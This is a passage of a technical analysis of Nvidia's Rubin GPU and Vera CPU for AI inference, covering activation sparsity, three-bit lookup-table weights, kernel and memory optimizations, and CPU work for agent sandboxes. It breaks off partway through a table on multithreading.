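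Skipping half the multiplications should double the peak rate from 35 petaflops to 70, but Nvidia advertises only 50. It does not explain the gap in its specification table. The peak would be 50 petaflops if the chip ran at 1.7 GHz instead of 2.38 GHz during sparse work, or if 60% of the operations used the sparse path and the rest ran dense.

The higher rate can help prefill but does little for the weight multiplications in decode. For DeepSeek-R1, those multiplications stay well below Rubin's balance point even when the rack is full of long conversations. Dropping activations doesn't reduce the amount of weight data the GPU reads either, because each token in a batch drops different activations and the GPU still needs all the weights.

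### From weights to activations

Nvidia introduced 2:4 sparsity in 2020 with its Ampere generation and intended it for weights. A developer had to prune the model by setting half of its weights to zero in the required pattern, then retrain it to recover the lost accuracy. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that "nobody used it" for this reason. Chu and colleagues also blame the loss of accuracy, which was worst at low precision.

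Chip designers responded to the lack of interest in sparsity. Blackwell Ultra is 50% faster than Blackwell at dense four-bit arithmetic but no faster at sparse, and AMD removed structured sparsity for the smallest number formats from the MI355X to save silicon.

Rubin drops activations as the model runs, instead of pruning its weights. Pruning weights means deciding once, for every future input, which ones matter least, whereas the GPU can choose which activations to drop for each token, without retraining the model. *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible N:M Activation Sparsity* (2025) reports that in tests on four language models, pruning activations consistently did less harm than pruning the same share of weights.

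The same study also compared 2:4 with looser rules that drop half the values, such as keeping any 16 out of 32. The 16:32 rule performed about 2.7 times better than 2:4 and almost as well as dropping values without a pattern. Large values often sit next to each other, and 2:4 has to drop some of them because it can keep only two in each group of four.

### Sparse attention, step by step

Nvidia's main example is attention, whose cost grows fastest as the context gets longer. In its July post on the GPU, Nvidia described this sequence:

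1. The Tensor Cores multiply the queries by the keys (*QK*ᵀ) without skipping anything. This produces a score for every pair of tokens, which the GPU holds in Tensor Memory, a store next to the Tensor Cores.
2. As the scores leave Tensor Memory, the hardware compresses them to two out of every four and records their positions.
3. Softmax, the step that turns scores into shares adding up to one, processes only the remaining scores.
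4. The Tensor Cores multiply the resulting shares by the value matrix *V*. They use the recorded positions to skip the rows of *V* that belong to dropped scores.
5. The output is an ordinary dense matrix, so the rest of the model needs no changes.

Nvidia said in its August talk at Hot Chips that steps 3 and 4 run about twice as fast, according to ServeTheHome. Step 1 takes as long as before. If the first multiplication, softmax and the second multiplication each took a third of the original time, attention as a whole would run 1.5 times as fast.

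A dropped score gives its token a share of zero, and how much this matters depends on the other scores in the group. Assuming that the hardware keeps the highest ones, a group of four tokens with no others around it would change like this:

| Scores | Shares with all four | Shares after dropping two |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 0 | 83%, 11%, 4%, 2% | 88%, 12%, 0%, 0% |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% |

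The model loses 6% of its attention in the first group and 50% in the second. The second case could arise when important tokens are next to each other, such as the digits of a phone number earlier in the text. The GPU would drop two of every four tokens in the number while keeping two of every four in the irrelevant text around it. The model could still recover the number, because it has many attention heads and layers, which may not all lose the same tokens. Finding out how often it fails would require tests on real models.

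### Two accounts of the same feature

At the January launch, Nvidia credited the 50 petaflops to "hardware-accelerated adaptive compression" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is a feature of the Transformer Engine, the part of the GPU that adapts the precision of a model's calculations. Descriptions of the feature from outside Nvidia have changed a good deal since then.

| | Chu and colleagues, February | Nvidia and Ibarra and colleagues, July | Nvidia at Hot Chips, August |
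|---|---|---|---|
| What the GPU drops | Only values that are already zero | Two of every four values | Near-zero values, in a 2:4 pattern |
| What the speedup depends on | The number of zeros in the data | The fixed pattern | The fixed pattern |
| How it is switched on | Automatically | In the kernel | By a flag in the inference software |
| Effect on accuracy | None | Nvidia published no data | Small, in Nvidia's tests |

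If the February account is right, the feature would not change the result, since multiplying by zero adds nothing. Reaching 50 petaflops would also depend on the workload. If the GPU could skip every zero, data with 30% zeros would raise the effective rate from 35 to 50 petaflops.

Many models don't have that many zeros. NVFP4 creates some by rounding, because any value smaller than 1/24 of the largest in its block becomes zero. If the values follow a bell curve, only about 7% of them round to zero, which would bring the rate to less than 38 petaflops.

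Some models have far more zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) measured an average of 92.7% in the feed-forward layers of Nvidia's Nemotron-H 8B, which use squared ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. If the zeros are scattered at random, 99.9% of the groups of four contain at least two, so Rubin could apply the 2:4 pattern there almost without loss. With 30% zeros, only 35% of the groups do, and the GPU would have to drop nonzero values in the others.

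Attention scores do not fit the February account. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, and *e*⁰ is 1, so a score of zero still gets a positive share of attention. Removing half the scores before softmax therefore changes the result, even if some of them are zero.

The later descriptions are probably right. Khaki and colleagues programmed Rubin's sparse instructions directly and describe a fixed format that stores two values per group of four. Nvidia also made the feature optional, which suggests that it can affect accuracy, since a lossless speedup could be on for everyone.

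### The evidence on accuracy

In a July post, Nvidia called its use of sparsity in attention "simple, safe, and effective" but gave no accuracy data. Ibarra and colleagues objected that discarding half the attention scores "is not obviously free". In February, Chu and colleagues had already reported that many engineers doubted the feature would work well, and thought it "very possible" that the 50-petaflop figure was pure marketing. CoreWeave's test of DeepSeek-R1 does not show whether the feature works well, because it does not appear to have used sparsity. If so, the speed CoreWeave measured came from other improvements.

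Nvidia answered at Hot Chips in August. It now proposed to drop near-zero values not only in attention scores but also in the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values, in the projection after attention and in the feed-forward layers. It said most models need no changes or fine-tuning. In the benchmark results it showed for a large Qwen3.5 model, measured on real hardware, the sparse version scored about as well as the dense one. Nvidia also showed two portraits from the image generator Qwen-Image, one made with dense 16-bit arithmetic and one with sparse NVFP4. ServeTheHome said they looked essentially identical but called the pair "just one handpicked data point".

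The Qwen results are better evidence than the portraits, but they come from the manufacturer and cover one language model. They show that the method can work, but not that it works for most models or for tasks that depend on finding one detail in a very long text, where dropping attention scores seems most likely to do harm.

The most detailed outside work on Rubin's sparse hardware is the November paper by Khaki and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Nebius, which Nvidia lists among the companies running Vera Rubin racks. They used sparsity for a different purpose, to try to recover some of the accuracy lost when activations are converted to four bits. That loss can be large even if the GPU drops nothing.

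The VR-SparseQuant method represents each block of activations as the sum of two 2:4 matrices. The first holds two values from each group of four on a coarse scale. The second uses a finer scale and can either fill in a value the first left out or correct the rounding error in one it kept. Together, the two matrices store as many values as one dense FP4 matrix and require as many multiplications.

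| Model and test | 16-bit | Dense FP4 | VR-SparseQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, AIME 2026 (math) | 87.8% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, AIME 2026 | 87.8% | 78.9% | 86.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.9% | 52.7% | 58.8% |

These figures are for the simplest way of rounding the weights. With AWQ, a better method, Qwen3.5-4B scored 80.0% on the math test in dense FP4 and 77.8% with VR-SparseQuant. The test has only 30 questions, which the researchers ran three times, so small differences mean little.

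The method improved accuracy but reduced speed. On Rubin GPUs, it took 7 to 27% longer than dense FP4 in ordinary GEMMs with inputs of 16 tokens or more, and 18 to 47% longer in mixture-of-experts layers. It was still up to 3.1 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

The paper therefore neither confirms nor refutes Nvidia's claim, which concerns a single sparse matrix with half its values permanently removed. But the sparse instructions that Khaki and colleagues used require weights in blocks of 32 instead of 16, and the coarser scales alone raised perplexity by 0.3 to 0.8%. A model released in NVFP4 would need its weights converted before it could use these instructions.

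As of early December 2026, nobody outside Nvidia appears to have published an accuracy test of the single-matrix mode. The tools needed for one are still being released. In December, Nvidia's *CUTLASS 4.9.0* (2026), a library for writing GEMM kernels, added 2:4 sparsity for four-bit numbers on Rubin to its Python tools, along with an example kernel. Until such tests exist, 35 petaflops is the safer figure for estimating the performance an arbitrary model can get from the chip.

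### Three-bit weights from a lookup table

Rubin can also compress weights without dropping any of them. In a mode that Ibarra and colleagues call LUT B, each weight is a three-bit index into a table of eight values. The Tensor Core looks up the value during the multiplication, so the software doesn't have to build an uncompressed copy of the weights.

A block of 8 × 64 = 512 weights shares one table, and each entry is an eight-bit FP8 number. A table might contain

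−1.5, −0.75, −0.25, 0, 0.125, 0.375, 0.875, 2

Counting from zero, a weight stored as index 5 then has the value 0.375. The eight entries take up 64 bits, so the storage per weight is

3 + 64 ÷ 512 = 3.125 bits

The spacing of NVFP4 values is fixed, but a table can have entries wherever the weights in its block are most common. For example, it could have more negative entries than positive ones. But a table has only eight values, compared with NVFP4's 15, and it covers 512 weights, while an NVFP4 scale covers 16. Ibarra and colleagues expect accuracy to depend on how well the software chooses the tables and on whether developers keep sensitive layers at higher precision.

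Their example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The memory for its weights would be:

- NVFP4: 2.8 trillion × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 1,575 GB, which needs six GPUs with 288 GB each
- Lookup tables: 2.8 trillion × 3.125 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,094 GB, which needs four

The saving is 481 GB. Ibarra and colleagues report 393.5 GB because they state 4.5 bits per weight but calculate with 4.25, the size of MXFP4. The number of GPUs is the same either way. Four GPUs would have only 58 GB left for KV caches and everything else, so a working system would use more.

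In a rack with 20.7 TB of memory, smaller weights help more by reducing the data read for each token than by saving space. For a single user of DeepSeek-R1, the active weights shrink from 20.8 to 14.5 GB per token. Reading them at 19.2 TB/s takes 0.75 milliseconds instead of 1.08, which makes this step 1.44 times as fast. The 50-petaflop rate gives no comparable speedup in decode.

Lookup tables lose their speed advantage over NVFP4 in large batches, because after the lookup the Tensor Cores multiply in FP8, at half the dense rate of NVFP4. Above roughly 180 tokens per weight, arithmetic limits the speed of the lookup method, and above about 256, NVFP4 is faster. In prefill, NVFP4 would be twice as fast. Lookup tables therefore suit services that give a few users very fast answers, provided that the model stays accurate enough with three-bit weights. When long conversations fill the rack's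 memory, the weights of a model like R1 are less than 2% of what the GPUs read at each step, so compressing them further hardly changes the speed.

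## How Rubin keeps its Tensor Cores busy during inference

During inference, a GPU's Tensor Cores often wait for data or for another part of the chip to finish an earlier step. In the same July 21, 2026 post that described sparse attention, Nvidia presented four other changes in Rubin that shorten these waits. They affect how the GPU copies data, how it steps through a matrix multiplication, how fast it computes exponentials, and when one kernel (a program that carries out one step of the model) can start using another's results.

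Nvidia's post doesn't give a separate speedup for any of the four changes, and as of early December 2026 no one appears to have published one. The post claims up to ten times more agentic throughput per unit of energy than Blackwell, but for the whole platform. That figure comes from an internal test with a two-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, according to Peddie in *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*. The contribution of each change can only be estimated, using the chip's peak rates and measurements on Blackwell.

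### Copying expert weights

Tensor Cores can't work directly on data in HBM. A kernel first has to copy it into shared memory, a small, fast store in each SM. The Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA) is hardware that does this copying. The kernel issues one instruction to copy a whole block of a matrix, and the TMA computes the addresses and moves the data while the rest of the SM does other work.

The TMA needs a descriptor, a 128-byte record of where the matrix is and how it is laid out. The record includes the starting address, the dimensions, the number format and the strides, which are the distances in memory from one row to the next. In DeepSeek-R1, one of the weight matrices in each expert has 2,048 rows of 7,168 numbers. In a four-bit format a row takes up 3,584 bytes, so row *i*, counting from zero, begins at

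starting address + *i* × 3,584 bytes

The matching matrices in the other experts have the same shape, format and stride. Only the starting address differs, but on Blackwell the descriptor includes the address. Blackwell kernels therefore kept a separate descriptor for every expert, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. Ibarra and colleagues describe another method, in which the kernel rewrites a single descriptor in memory each time it moves to a new expert. The kernel then has to synchronize before the next copy, because the TMA might otherwise use the old address.

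On Rubin, the copy instruction can contain the address. Nvidia calls this an inline descriptor update, and programmers request it with the `.override` qualifier. The descriptor stays in memory as a template, and the instruction replaces the address or strides for that copy only. One descriptor then works for every expert with the same layout, and the kernel doesn't have to wait for the descriptor to be rewritten.

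The saving is in time more than in memory. Descriptors for all three matrices in each of R1's 14,848 routed experts would take up less than 6 MB. But the GPU spends very little time on each expert in decode. Rubin can read an expert's weights, about 25 MB in NVFP4, in 1.3 microseconds at 19.2 TB/s. One trip to HBM takes several hundred nanoseconds on recent GPUs, and Ibarra and colleagues think it unlikely that Rubin improves on Blackwell's memory latency. A kernel that waited for one trip at every expert would lose a large part of its time, although a well-written kernel hides some of the delay by preparing the next descriptor early.

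In a prefill of 100,000 tokens, the arithmetic for one expert takes about 8 microseconds, so the same delay matters about a sixth as much. This agrees with Ibarra and colleagues, who expect the change to speed up decode at low batch sizes.

Some Blackwell software already avoids the problem by storing the experts' weights back to back in memory. A kernel can then treat them as one three-dimensional array with a single descriptor, because the TMA can copy from multidimensional arrays, as Nvidia's *Asynchronous Data Copies* explains. Inline updates help when the matrices are scattered, and they also remove a source of errors. According to the release notes in Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.5*, kernels that rewrote descriptor addresses on Blackwell and newer GPUs could intermittently access memory illegally, and developers have to recompile them to get the fix.

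### Longer steps through a matrix multiplication

A GEMM multiplies a matrix *A* with *M* rows and *K* columns by a matrix *B* with *K* rows and *N* columns. In a language model, *M* is usually the number of tokens, *K* the number of inputs per token and *N* the number of outputs per token. Each output is a sum of *K* products:

*C*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *A*ᵢₖ*B*ₖⱼ

The kernel divides the *M* × *N* outputs into tiles and assigns each tile to an SM. The SM works along *K* in steps. At each step its Tensor Cores multiply a slice of *A* by a slice of *B* and add the products to running totals, called accumulators. Blackwell's four-bit instruction covers 64 values along *K*, and Rubin has a new one that covers 128. With *K* = 256, the steps are:

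- Blackwell: 1–64, 65–128, 129–192, 193–256
- Rubin: 1–128, 129–256

Nvidia's post illustrates the same reduction from four steps to two. Blackwell Ultra had an instruction for 96 values, which Nvidia added to its instruction set in *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 8.8*. Ibarra and colleagues call that size "awkward". The dimensions of language models are often multiples of 128 but less often multiples of 96. R1's 7,168 inputs divide into 112 steps of 64 or 56 steps of 128, but they don't divide evenly into steps of 96. Rubin still supports the 96-value instruction.

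Nvidia doubled each SM's four-bit and eight-bit rate by doubling the step, so the 35-petaflop peak already includes that gain. Prefill benefits directly. In decode, the kernel issues fewer instructions and checks less often whether the next slice is ready, but the weights don't arrive any faster.

Nvidia argues that the change matters more when engineers split a model across many GPUs. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share one matrix multiplication, often by dividing its outputs. The table shows this for the same R1 matrix, with a batch of up to 128 tokens and tiles 128 outputs wide.

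| GPUs sharing the matrix | Outputs per GPU | Tiles per GPU | Steps per tile, Blackwell | Steps per tile, Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 16 | 112 | 56 |
| 8 | 256 | 2 | 112 | 56 |

Splitting the work across eight GPUs gives each GPU fewer tiles, but every output still needs all 7,168 inputs. If an SM works on only one tile, adding GPUs doesn't shorten its loop, but processing more inputs per step does.

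How often this happens depends on how engineers divide the model. They commonly split the second matrix of a feed-forward network along *K* instead, which shortens the loop but requires the GPUs to add up their partial sums over the network. Large MoE systems often place whole experts on different GPUs without slicing the matrices. CoreWeave's test of DeepSeek-R1 used this arrangement, called wide expert parallelism. A kernel can also split *K* among several SMs within one GPU, which requires an extra addition at the end.

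### Exponentials

In attention, the Tensor Cores do two matrix multiplications, with a softmax between them. Softmax computes an exponential for every score, which the Tensor Cores can't do, so this work goes to separate special function units (SFUs) in each SM. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) points out that four-bit arithmetic speeds up the multiplications but not the work between them, which then becomes the bottleneck.

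A Blackwell SM computes 16 exponentials per clock cycle, compared with 8,192 operations in 16-bit matrix multiplication, according to *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026). Nvidia published only the ratios between generations. Taking 16 as the starting point for both formats gives these rates per SM and clock cycle:

| | FP32 exponentials | FP16/BF16 exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 16 | 16 |
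| Blackwell Ultra | 32 | 32 |
| Rubin | 32 | 64 |

Suppose each attention head uses keys and values of 128 numbers. Comparing a query with a key takes 128 multiply-adds, and adding the weighted value to the output takes another 128. Each score therefore costs 256 multiply-adds and one exponential. In FP8, a Blackwell SM performs 8,192 multiply-adds per cycle and a Rubin SM 16,384, so the time per score is:

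- Blackwell: 256 ÷ 8,192 = 1/32 of a cycle for the matrices, 1/16 for the exponential
- Rubin: 256 ÷ 16,384 = 1/64 of a cycle for the matrices, 1/64 for the exponential

If the SFUs do all the exponentials, Blackwell's Tensor Cores are idle half the time, while Rubin's can work continuously.

This calculation ignores the rest of softmax, such as finding the largest score in each row. It assumes peak rates, 16-bit exponentials on Rubin, no sparsity, and complete overlap between exponentials and multiplications. Kernels come close to complete overlap with ping-pong pipelining, which *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) describes. Two groups of threads take turns, so one uses the Tensor Cores while the other computes its softmax.

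The balance changes with the number format. Attention kernels often process 128 queries and 128 keys at a time, which gives 16,384 scores. The clock cycles for one such tile are:

| Format of the matrices | Blackwell: matrices | Blackwell: exponentials | Rubin: matrices | Rubin: 16-bit exponentials | Rubin: FP32 exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 256 | 512 |
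| FP8 | 512 | 1,024 | 256 | 256 | 512 |
| NVFP4 | 256 | 1,024 | 128 | 256 | 512 |

In BF16, Rubin's multiplications take longer than its exponentials, so faster SFUs help little. In NVFP4, the exponentials are still the slower part, even on Rubin. If a kernel needs FP32 exponentials, Rubin's FP8 attention is as unbalanced as Blackwell's.

Sixteen bits are probably enough for computing the exponential when the kernel then converts the results to FP8. Kernels subtract the largest score in a row from every score in that row, so the inputs to the exponential are zero or negative. Rounding an input between −8 and −16 to FP16 changes the exponential by at most 0.4%, and rounding it to BF16 changes it by at most about 3%. Converting the result to the common FP8 format can change it by about 6%.

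*Approximating Softmax* also describes how programmers deal with the bottleneck on Blackwell. FlashAttention-4, an attention kernel for that generation, computes 10 to 25% of each row's exponentials on the CUDA cores instead of the SFUs. It works with powers of two and splits each exponent into a whole number and a fraction, for example

2^(−3.4) = 2^(−4) × 2^(0.6)

The whole number goes straight into the exponent bits of the result, and a cubic polynomial approximates the power of the fraction.

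Even with this method, exponentials can take longer than the multiplications. *MpFA* (2026) reports measurements from a Blackwell kernel that multiplied queries and keys in NVFP4 and values in FP8. The researchers switched off parts of the kernel in turn to measure how much time each added. For one tile, the exponentials took 417 cycles and the two matrix multiplications took 384, exactly the number expected at peak rates. The other softmax steps took 178 cycles, which Rubin's faster exponentials will not shorten.

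Comparing 1,024 cycles on Blackwell with 256 on Rubin therefore overstates the gain, because good Blackwell kernels compute some of the exponentials outside the SFUs. If such a kernel already runs FP8 attention as fast as Blackwell's Tensor Cores allow, Rubin can be at most 3.5 times as fast, the ratio of the two chips' peak FP8 speeds.

Blackwell Ultra already balanced FP8 attention, with the matrix arithmetic and the exponentials taking 512 cycles each. *FLAMIA* (2026), which describes attention kernels for training, confirms this in practice. Computing some exponentials with polynomials slowed its pure FP8 version on Blackwell Ultra, so its developers turned the method off. Rubin's Tensor Cores are twice as fast per SM. With the old SFUs, they would have had to wait for exponentials again, wasting much of their added speed in attention. Speeding up both units together is a small example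 of codesign inside one chip.

Prefill gains the most because it computes a score for every pair of tokens. In DeepSeek-R1's prefill, each score takes 320 multiply-adds, 192 to compute it from the query and key and 128 to apply it to the value. When these multiplications run in FP8, the exponentials limit Blackwell's speed. On Rubin, the matrix multiplications take slightly longer than the exponentials if the exponentials are computed in 16-bit precision.

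Faster exponentials speed up decode very little, because reading the cache takes far longer than computing them. For each earlier token, a conventional attention head reads 256 bytes from an FP8 cache and computes one exponential. Rubin's memory can supply each SM with about 36 bytes per cycle, so the read takes about 7 cycles, while the exponential takes 1/64 of a cycle. In many models, several query heads share a cached key and value, but even with 16 heads sharing, the exponentials take only a quarter of a cycle. Faster exponentials mainly shorten the wait before the first token, although Nvidia's post presents faster attention as a way to give each user more tokens per second.

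### Starting the next kernel early

A GPU runs a model as a long series of kernels, many of which need the previous kernel's output. Each kernel divides its work into thread blocks, and each block runs on one SM. The blocks rarely finish at the same time, so some SMs run out of work while the last blocks are still running.

In a simplified example, a GPU with only two SMs runs a producer kernel with three blocks, P1 to P3, and a consumer kernel with three blocks, C1 to C3. Each block takes 4 microseconds, and each consumer block needs the output of the producer block with the same number.

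| Time | Blackwell, SM 1 | Blackwell, SM 2 | Rubin, SM 1 | Rubin, SM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 µs | P1 | P2 | P1 | P2 |
| 4–8 µs | P3 | waiting | P3 | C1 |
| 8–12 µs | C1 | C2 | C2 | C3 |
| 12–16 µs | C3 | idle | finished | finished |

On Blackwell, C1 can't use P1's output at 4 microseconds, even though P1 is done. A feature called programmatic dependent launch lets the consumer's blocks start early and prepare, for instance by loading weights, but they must wait for every producer block before using any of the producer's output. Rubin lets the consumer wait for individual thread blocks, according to Ibarra and colleagues. C1 then runs while P3 is still working, and the two kernels finish after 12 microseconds instead of 16.

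Real kernels don't always pair up this neatly. When one GEMM feeds another, each consumer block needs all the first GEMM's outputs for its tokens. Prefill has many tiles of tokens, so the second GEMM can start on those that are complete. In decode, all the tokens in a batch may fit into one tile, in which case each consumer block needs results from every producer block. It can still start its loop along *K* with the slices that are ready, but only if the programmer has written the kernel that way.

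Nvidia still expects the change to give each user more tokens per second, because decode consists of many short kernels. If each of R1's 61 layers runs ten kernels and Rubin saves one microsecond per kernel, a decode step becomes about 0.6 milliseconds shorter. That is 6% of the 10 milliseconds available at 100 tokens per second. Prefill kernels run much longer, so saving a microsecond between them matters less.

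Some programmers avoid the gaps by merging many steps into one "megakernel" and managing the dependencies in their own code. Ibarra and colleagues write that Blackwell's feature fell far short of the overlap these programmers want. Rubin should give ordinary kernels some of the benefit of a megakernel. A separate feature, called counted writes, reduces the time Rubin spends waiting for data from other GPUs.

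### Larger on-chip memories

Each Rubin SM can also expand its shared memory from 228 to 328 KiB, according to Nvidia's *Compute Capabilities*. At the larger size, the 224 SMs have about 72 MiB in total, roughly twice Blackwell's total. Ibarra and colleagues describe the larger size as an oversized mode, with 228 KiB as the default.

Part of the increase in shared memory comes from space previously left for the L1 cache. The two divide one pool of memory in each SM, which grew from 256 KiB on Blackwell to 336 KiB on Rubin. A kernel that takes all 328 KiB of shared memory on Rubin therefore leaves only 8 KiB for the cache, compared with 28 KiB on Blackwell.

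One use for the extra shared memory is to keep more data in transit from HBM at once. To use the full bandwidth, a GPU has to request data well before it needs it, and the amount in transit at any moment is the bandwidth multiplied by the latency. Rubin has 2.4 times Blackwell's bandwidth but only 1.4 times as many SMs. If latency is the same, each SM must have about 1.7 times as much data in transit, and needs space to receive it. Shared memory grew by a factor of 1.44, which helps decode most.

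Tensor Memory, where the Tensor Cores keep their accumulators, grew from 512 to 576 columns per SM. A column holds 128 numbers of four bytes each, or 512 bytes, so the capacity rose from 256 to 288 KiB. (Ibarra and colleagues give these two sizes in reverse order, but their column counts are right.)

Rubin's additional 64 columns of Tensor Memory can hold the scale factors that four-bit arithmetic needs. The accumulators for a tile of 128 × 256 outputs fill 256 columns, and kernels often keep two such tiles so that the Tensor Cores can fill one while other units process the results of the other. On Blackwell, the two tiles take up all 512 columns, so programmers had to fit the scale factors in by reusing parts of the accumulator space at exactly the right moments. Ibarra and colleagues expect the additional columns to simplify these kernels greatly.

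### Why old kernels run but need retuning

When Nvidia moved from Hopper to Blackwell, programmers had to rewrite their fastest matrix kernels from scratch. According to Ibarra and colleagues, Rubin can run Blackwell kernels from the important libraries, including Nvidia's CUTLASS and DeepSeek's DeepGEMM and FlashMLA. They consider Rubin's SM design a small step from Blackwell's, and expect its successor, Feynman, to require many rewrites.

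Whether a program compiled for Blackwell runs on Rubin without changes depends on the target its developer chose. Nvidia gives each GPU design a version number, called its compute capability, which is 10.0 for Blackwell, 10.3 for Blackwell Ultra and 10.7 for Rubin. Code built for compute_100f uses only features that all three share and runs on each of them. Code built for compute_100a can use every feature of the original Blackwell but runs on no other chip, so developers have to compile it again for Rubin.

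A Blackwell kernel running on Rubin is still designed for the older chip. It takes shorter steps along *K*, does not put addresses into its copy instructions, and fits its data into 228 KiB. It may also compute exponentials with polynomials that Rubin no longer needs. *FLAMIA* shows that keeping such an older optimization can slow a kernel on Blackwell Ultra. Companies can get a system working early with old kernels, but they need new or retuned ones to reach full speed.

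The software tools for keeping Rubin's Tensor Cores busy arrived in stages. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* announced Rubin support only as a preview, so developers could start adapting their programs. On November 4, Nvidia (2026) announced general availability of Rubin support with CUDA 13.5, the next version of its programming platform. Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, now has functions specific to Rubin. Triton's *NVIDIA Rubin* lists instructions that add or multiply four FP8 or FP4 values at once and a layout for scale factors in Tensor Memory. Khaki and colleagues' sparse kernels and the examples in CUTLASS 4.9 are also specific to Rubin.

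Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, has supported Rubin since CUDA 13.4. Its release notes give Rubin performance figures only for double precision (FP64). Emulated FP64 multiplication runs at up to 212 teraflops, slightly more than the 200 Nvidia announced in January, and relies on a new number type called TI16. CUDA 13.5 made some related double-precision routines up to 1.7 times as fast on Vera Rubin.

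The notes on Rubin's four-bit arithmetic, which matters most in inference, mainly list bug fixes. With certain settings, the library could return wrong results for NVFP4 multiplications on Blackwell Ultra and Rubin. Nvidia fixed this in an update to CUDA 13.4, then fixed another error, in grouped GEMMs, in CUDA 13.5. Grouped GEMMs combine many separate multiplications into one operation and are common in mixture-of-experts layers.

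With general support in place, outside researchers can measure each change the way *MpFA* measured softmax on Blackwell. They would run the same Rubin kernel with and without one feature, such as inline descriptor updates, and compare cycle counts.

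## The Vera CPU and the memory it shares with the GPUs

A Rubin GPU can't run a model service by itself. Software on a CPU turns text into tokens, selects the requests for the next batch, launches the kernels and moves data to where the GPUs need it. If this software falls behind, the GPUs sit idle. In the NVL72, each Vera CPU does this work for two GPUs.

Agents give CPUs a second job, which is to run the commands that the agents' models write. A coding agent's model might write a command to compile a program, run its tests or search a database. A CPU usually runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which faulty code can do no damage, and the model continues once it has the result. A single session may involve hundreds of these trips between GPU and CPU, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Performance Claims And Olympus Core Architecture Revealed*.

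As GPUs get faster, the CPU accounts for a larger share of the total time a task takes. Suppose one step of an agent's task takes 3 seconds on the GPU and 2 seconds on the CPU. A GPU that is 2.4 times as fast cuts the step from 5 seconds to 3.25, making it only 1.5 times as fast overall. If the CPU also becomes 1.5 times as fast, the step takes 2.6 seconds, which is 1.9 times as fast as the original.

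During those 2 seconds, the GPU can work on other users' requests, but the waiting agent's KV cache still takes up GPU memory. Delays do more harm in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. CPUs run many of the evaluations that produce the scores, and Nvidia says some finish too late to influence the next training step. The model then takes longer to learn, and the tokens it generated for those tasks are wasted.

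An NVL72's GPU memory can hold roughly 5,800 long conversations, but the rack has only 3,168 CPU cores, which also have to run the rack itself. Large agent services will therefore probably run many of their sandboxes elsewhere. Nvidia sells a separate rack for this, with 256 Vera CPUs and capacity for more than 22,500 sandboxes, about one per core.

### From Grace to Vera

Vera replaces Grace, the CPU in Nvidia's Blackwell racks. Both use the Arm instruction set, but Grace has cores designed by Arm, while Vera has Nvidia's own core, Olympus. The table is based on a comparison in ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU*.

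| | Grace | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 72 | 88 |
| Threads | 72 | 176 |
| L2 cache per core | 1 MB | 2 MB |
| L3 cache, shared by all cores | 114 MB | 164 MB |
| Memory | up to 480 GB | up to 1.5 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | up to 512 GB/s | up to 1.2 TB/s |
| Link to the GPUs, both directions | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Power | 250 W | 250–450 W |

Nvidia's earlier specifications listed a 162 MB L3 cache. The core count rose by only 22%, so most of the improvement must come from faster cores and memory. Memory bandwidth per core nearly doubled, from about 7 to 14 GB/s.

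The memory is LPDDR5X, a low-power type common in phones and laptops. Vera has eight memory controllers, each 128 bits wide, and every line carries 9.6 billion transfers per second:

8 × 128 bits × 9.6 billion per second ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 1.23 TB/s

Manufacturers normally solder LPDDR memory to the board. Vera uses removable modules called SOCAMM2, so technicians can replace a faulty module without replacing the CPU. According to Nvidia's July white paper, which GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture* reproduces, a full set of modules for one CPU draws 30 to 40 watts, while the memory of a large conventional server can draw well over 100. Across a rack's 36 CPUs, that saves at least 2 kilowatts.

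### What an Olympus core does differently

The programs that agents call are much less regular than a language model's matrix multiplications. A Python interpreter or a compiler constantly reaches branches, points where the next instruction depends on a result the core doesn't have yet. A modern core predicts which way the program will go and keeps executing instructions along that path, then discards that work if the prediction was wrong.

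Olympus can decode ten instructions per cycle, so a mispredicted branch can waste a lot of decoding capacity. If a misprediction delays the core by 15 cycles, it could have decoded up to 150 instructions in that time. Nvidia therefore added a neural branch predictor, which learns patterns over a longer stretch of the program than conventional predictors do, and the core can follow two taken branches per cycle. Olympus also predicts some values before the program has computed them and checks them afterwards. According to the white paper, Olympus completes 1.5 times as many instructions per cycle as Grace's core.

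Another addition, the graph prefetcher, speeds up programs that look up one value in order to find the address of another. A program that ranks web pages, for example, may repeatedly read

rank[neighbor[*i*]]

An ordinary prefetcher detects that the program reads the list of neighbors in order and fetches the next entries early. It can't fetch the ranks early, because their addresses depend on entries that haven't arrived. The Olympus prefetcher learns how the two reads are connected. It then fetches the neighbors further ahead and uses them to request the ranks before the program does. As far as ServeTheHome knows, neither AMD nor Intel has a similar prefetcher.

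### Two threads in one core

Each Olympus core can run two threads, or independent sequences of instructions. This helps sandboxes, which often have a main program and background work such as logging or network traffic. Nvidia calls its method spatial multithreading because it divides the core's hardware between the two threads instead of letting them compete for all of it.

Suppose thread A could use eight of the ten decoding slots in each cycle and thread B could use four. The table compares three ways of sharing the slots.

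| Method | Thread A | Thread B | Total per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, one cycle each | 4 on average | 2 on average | 6 |
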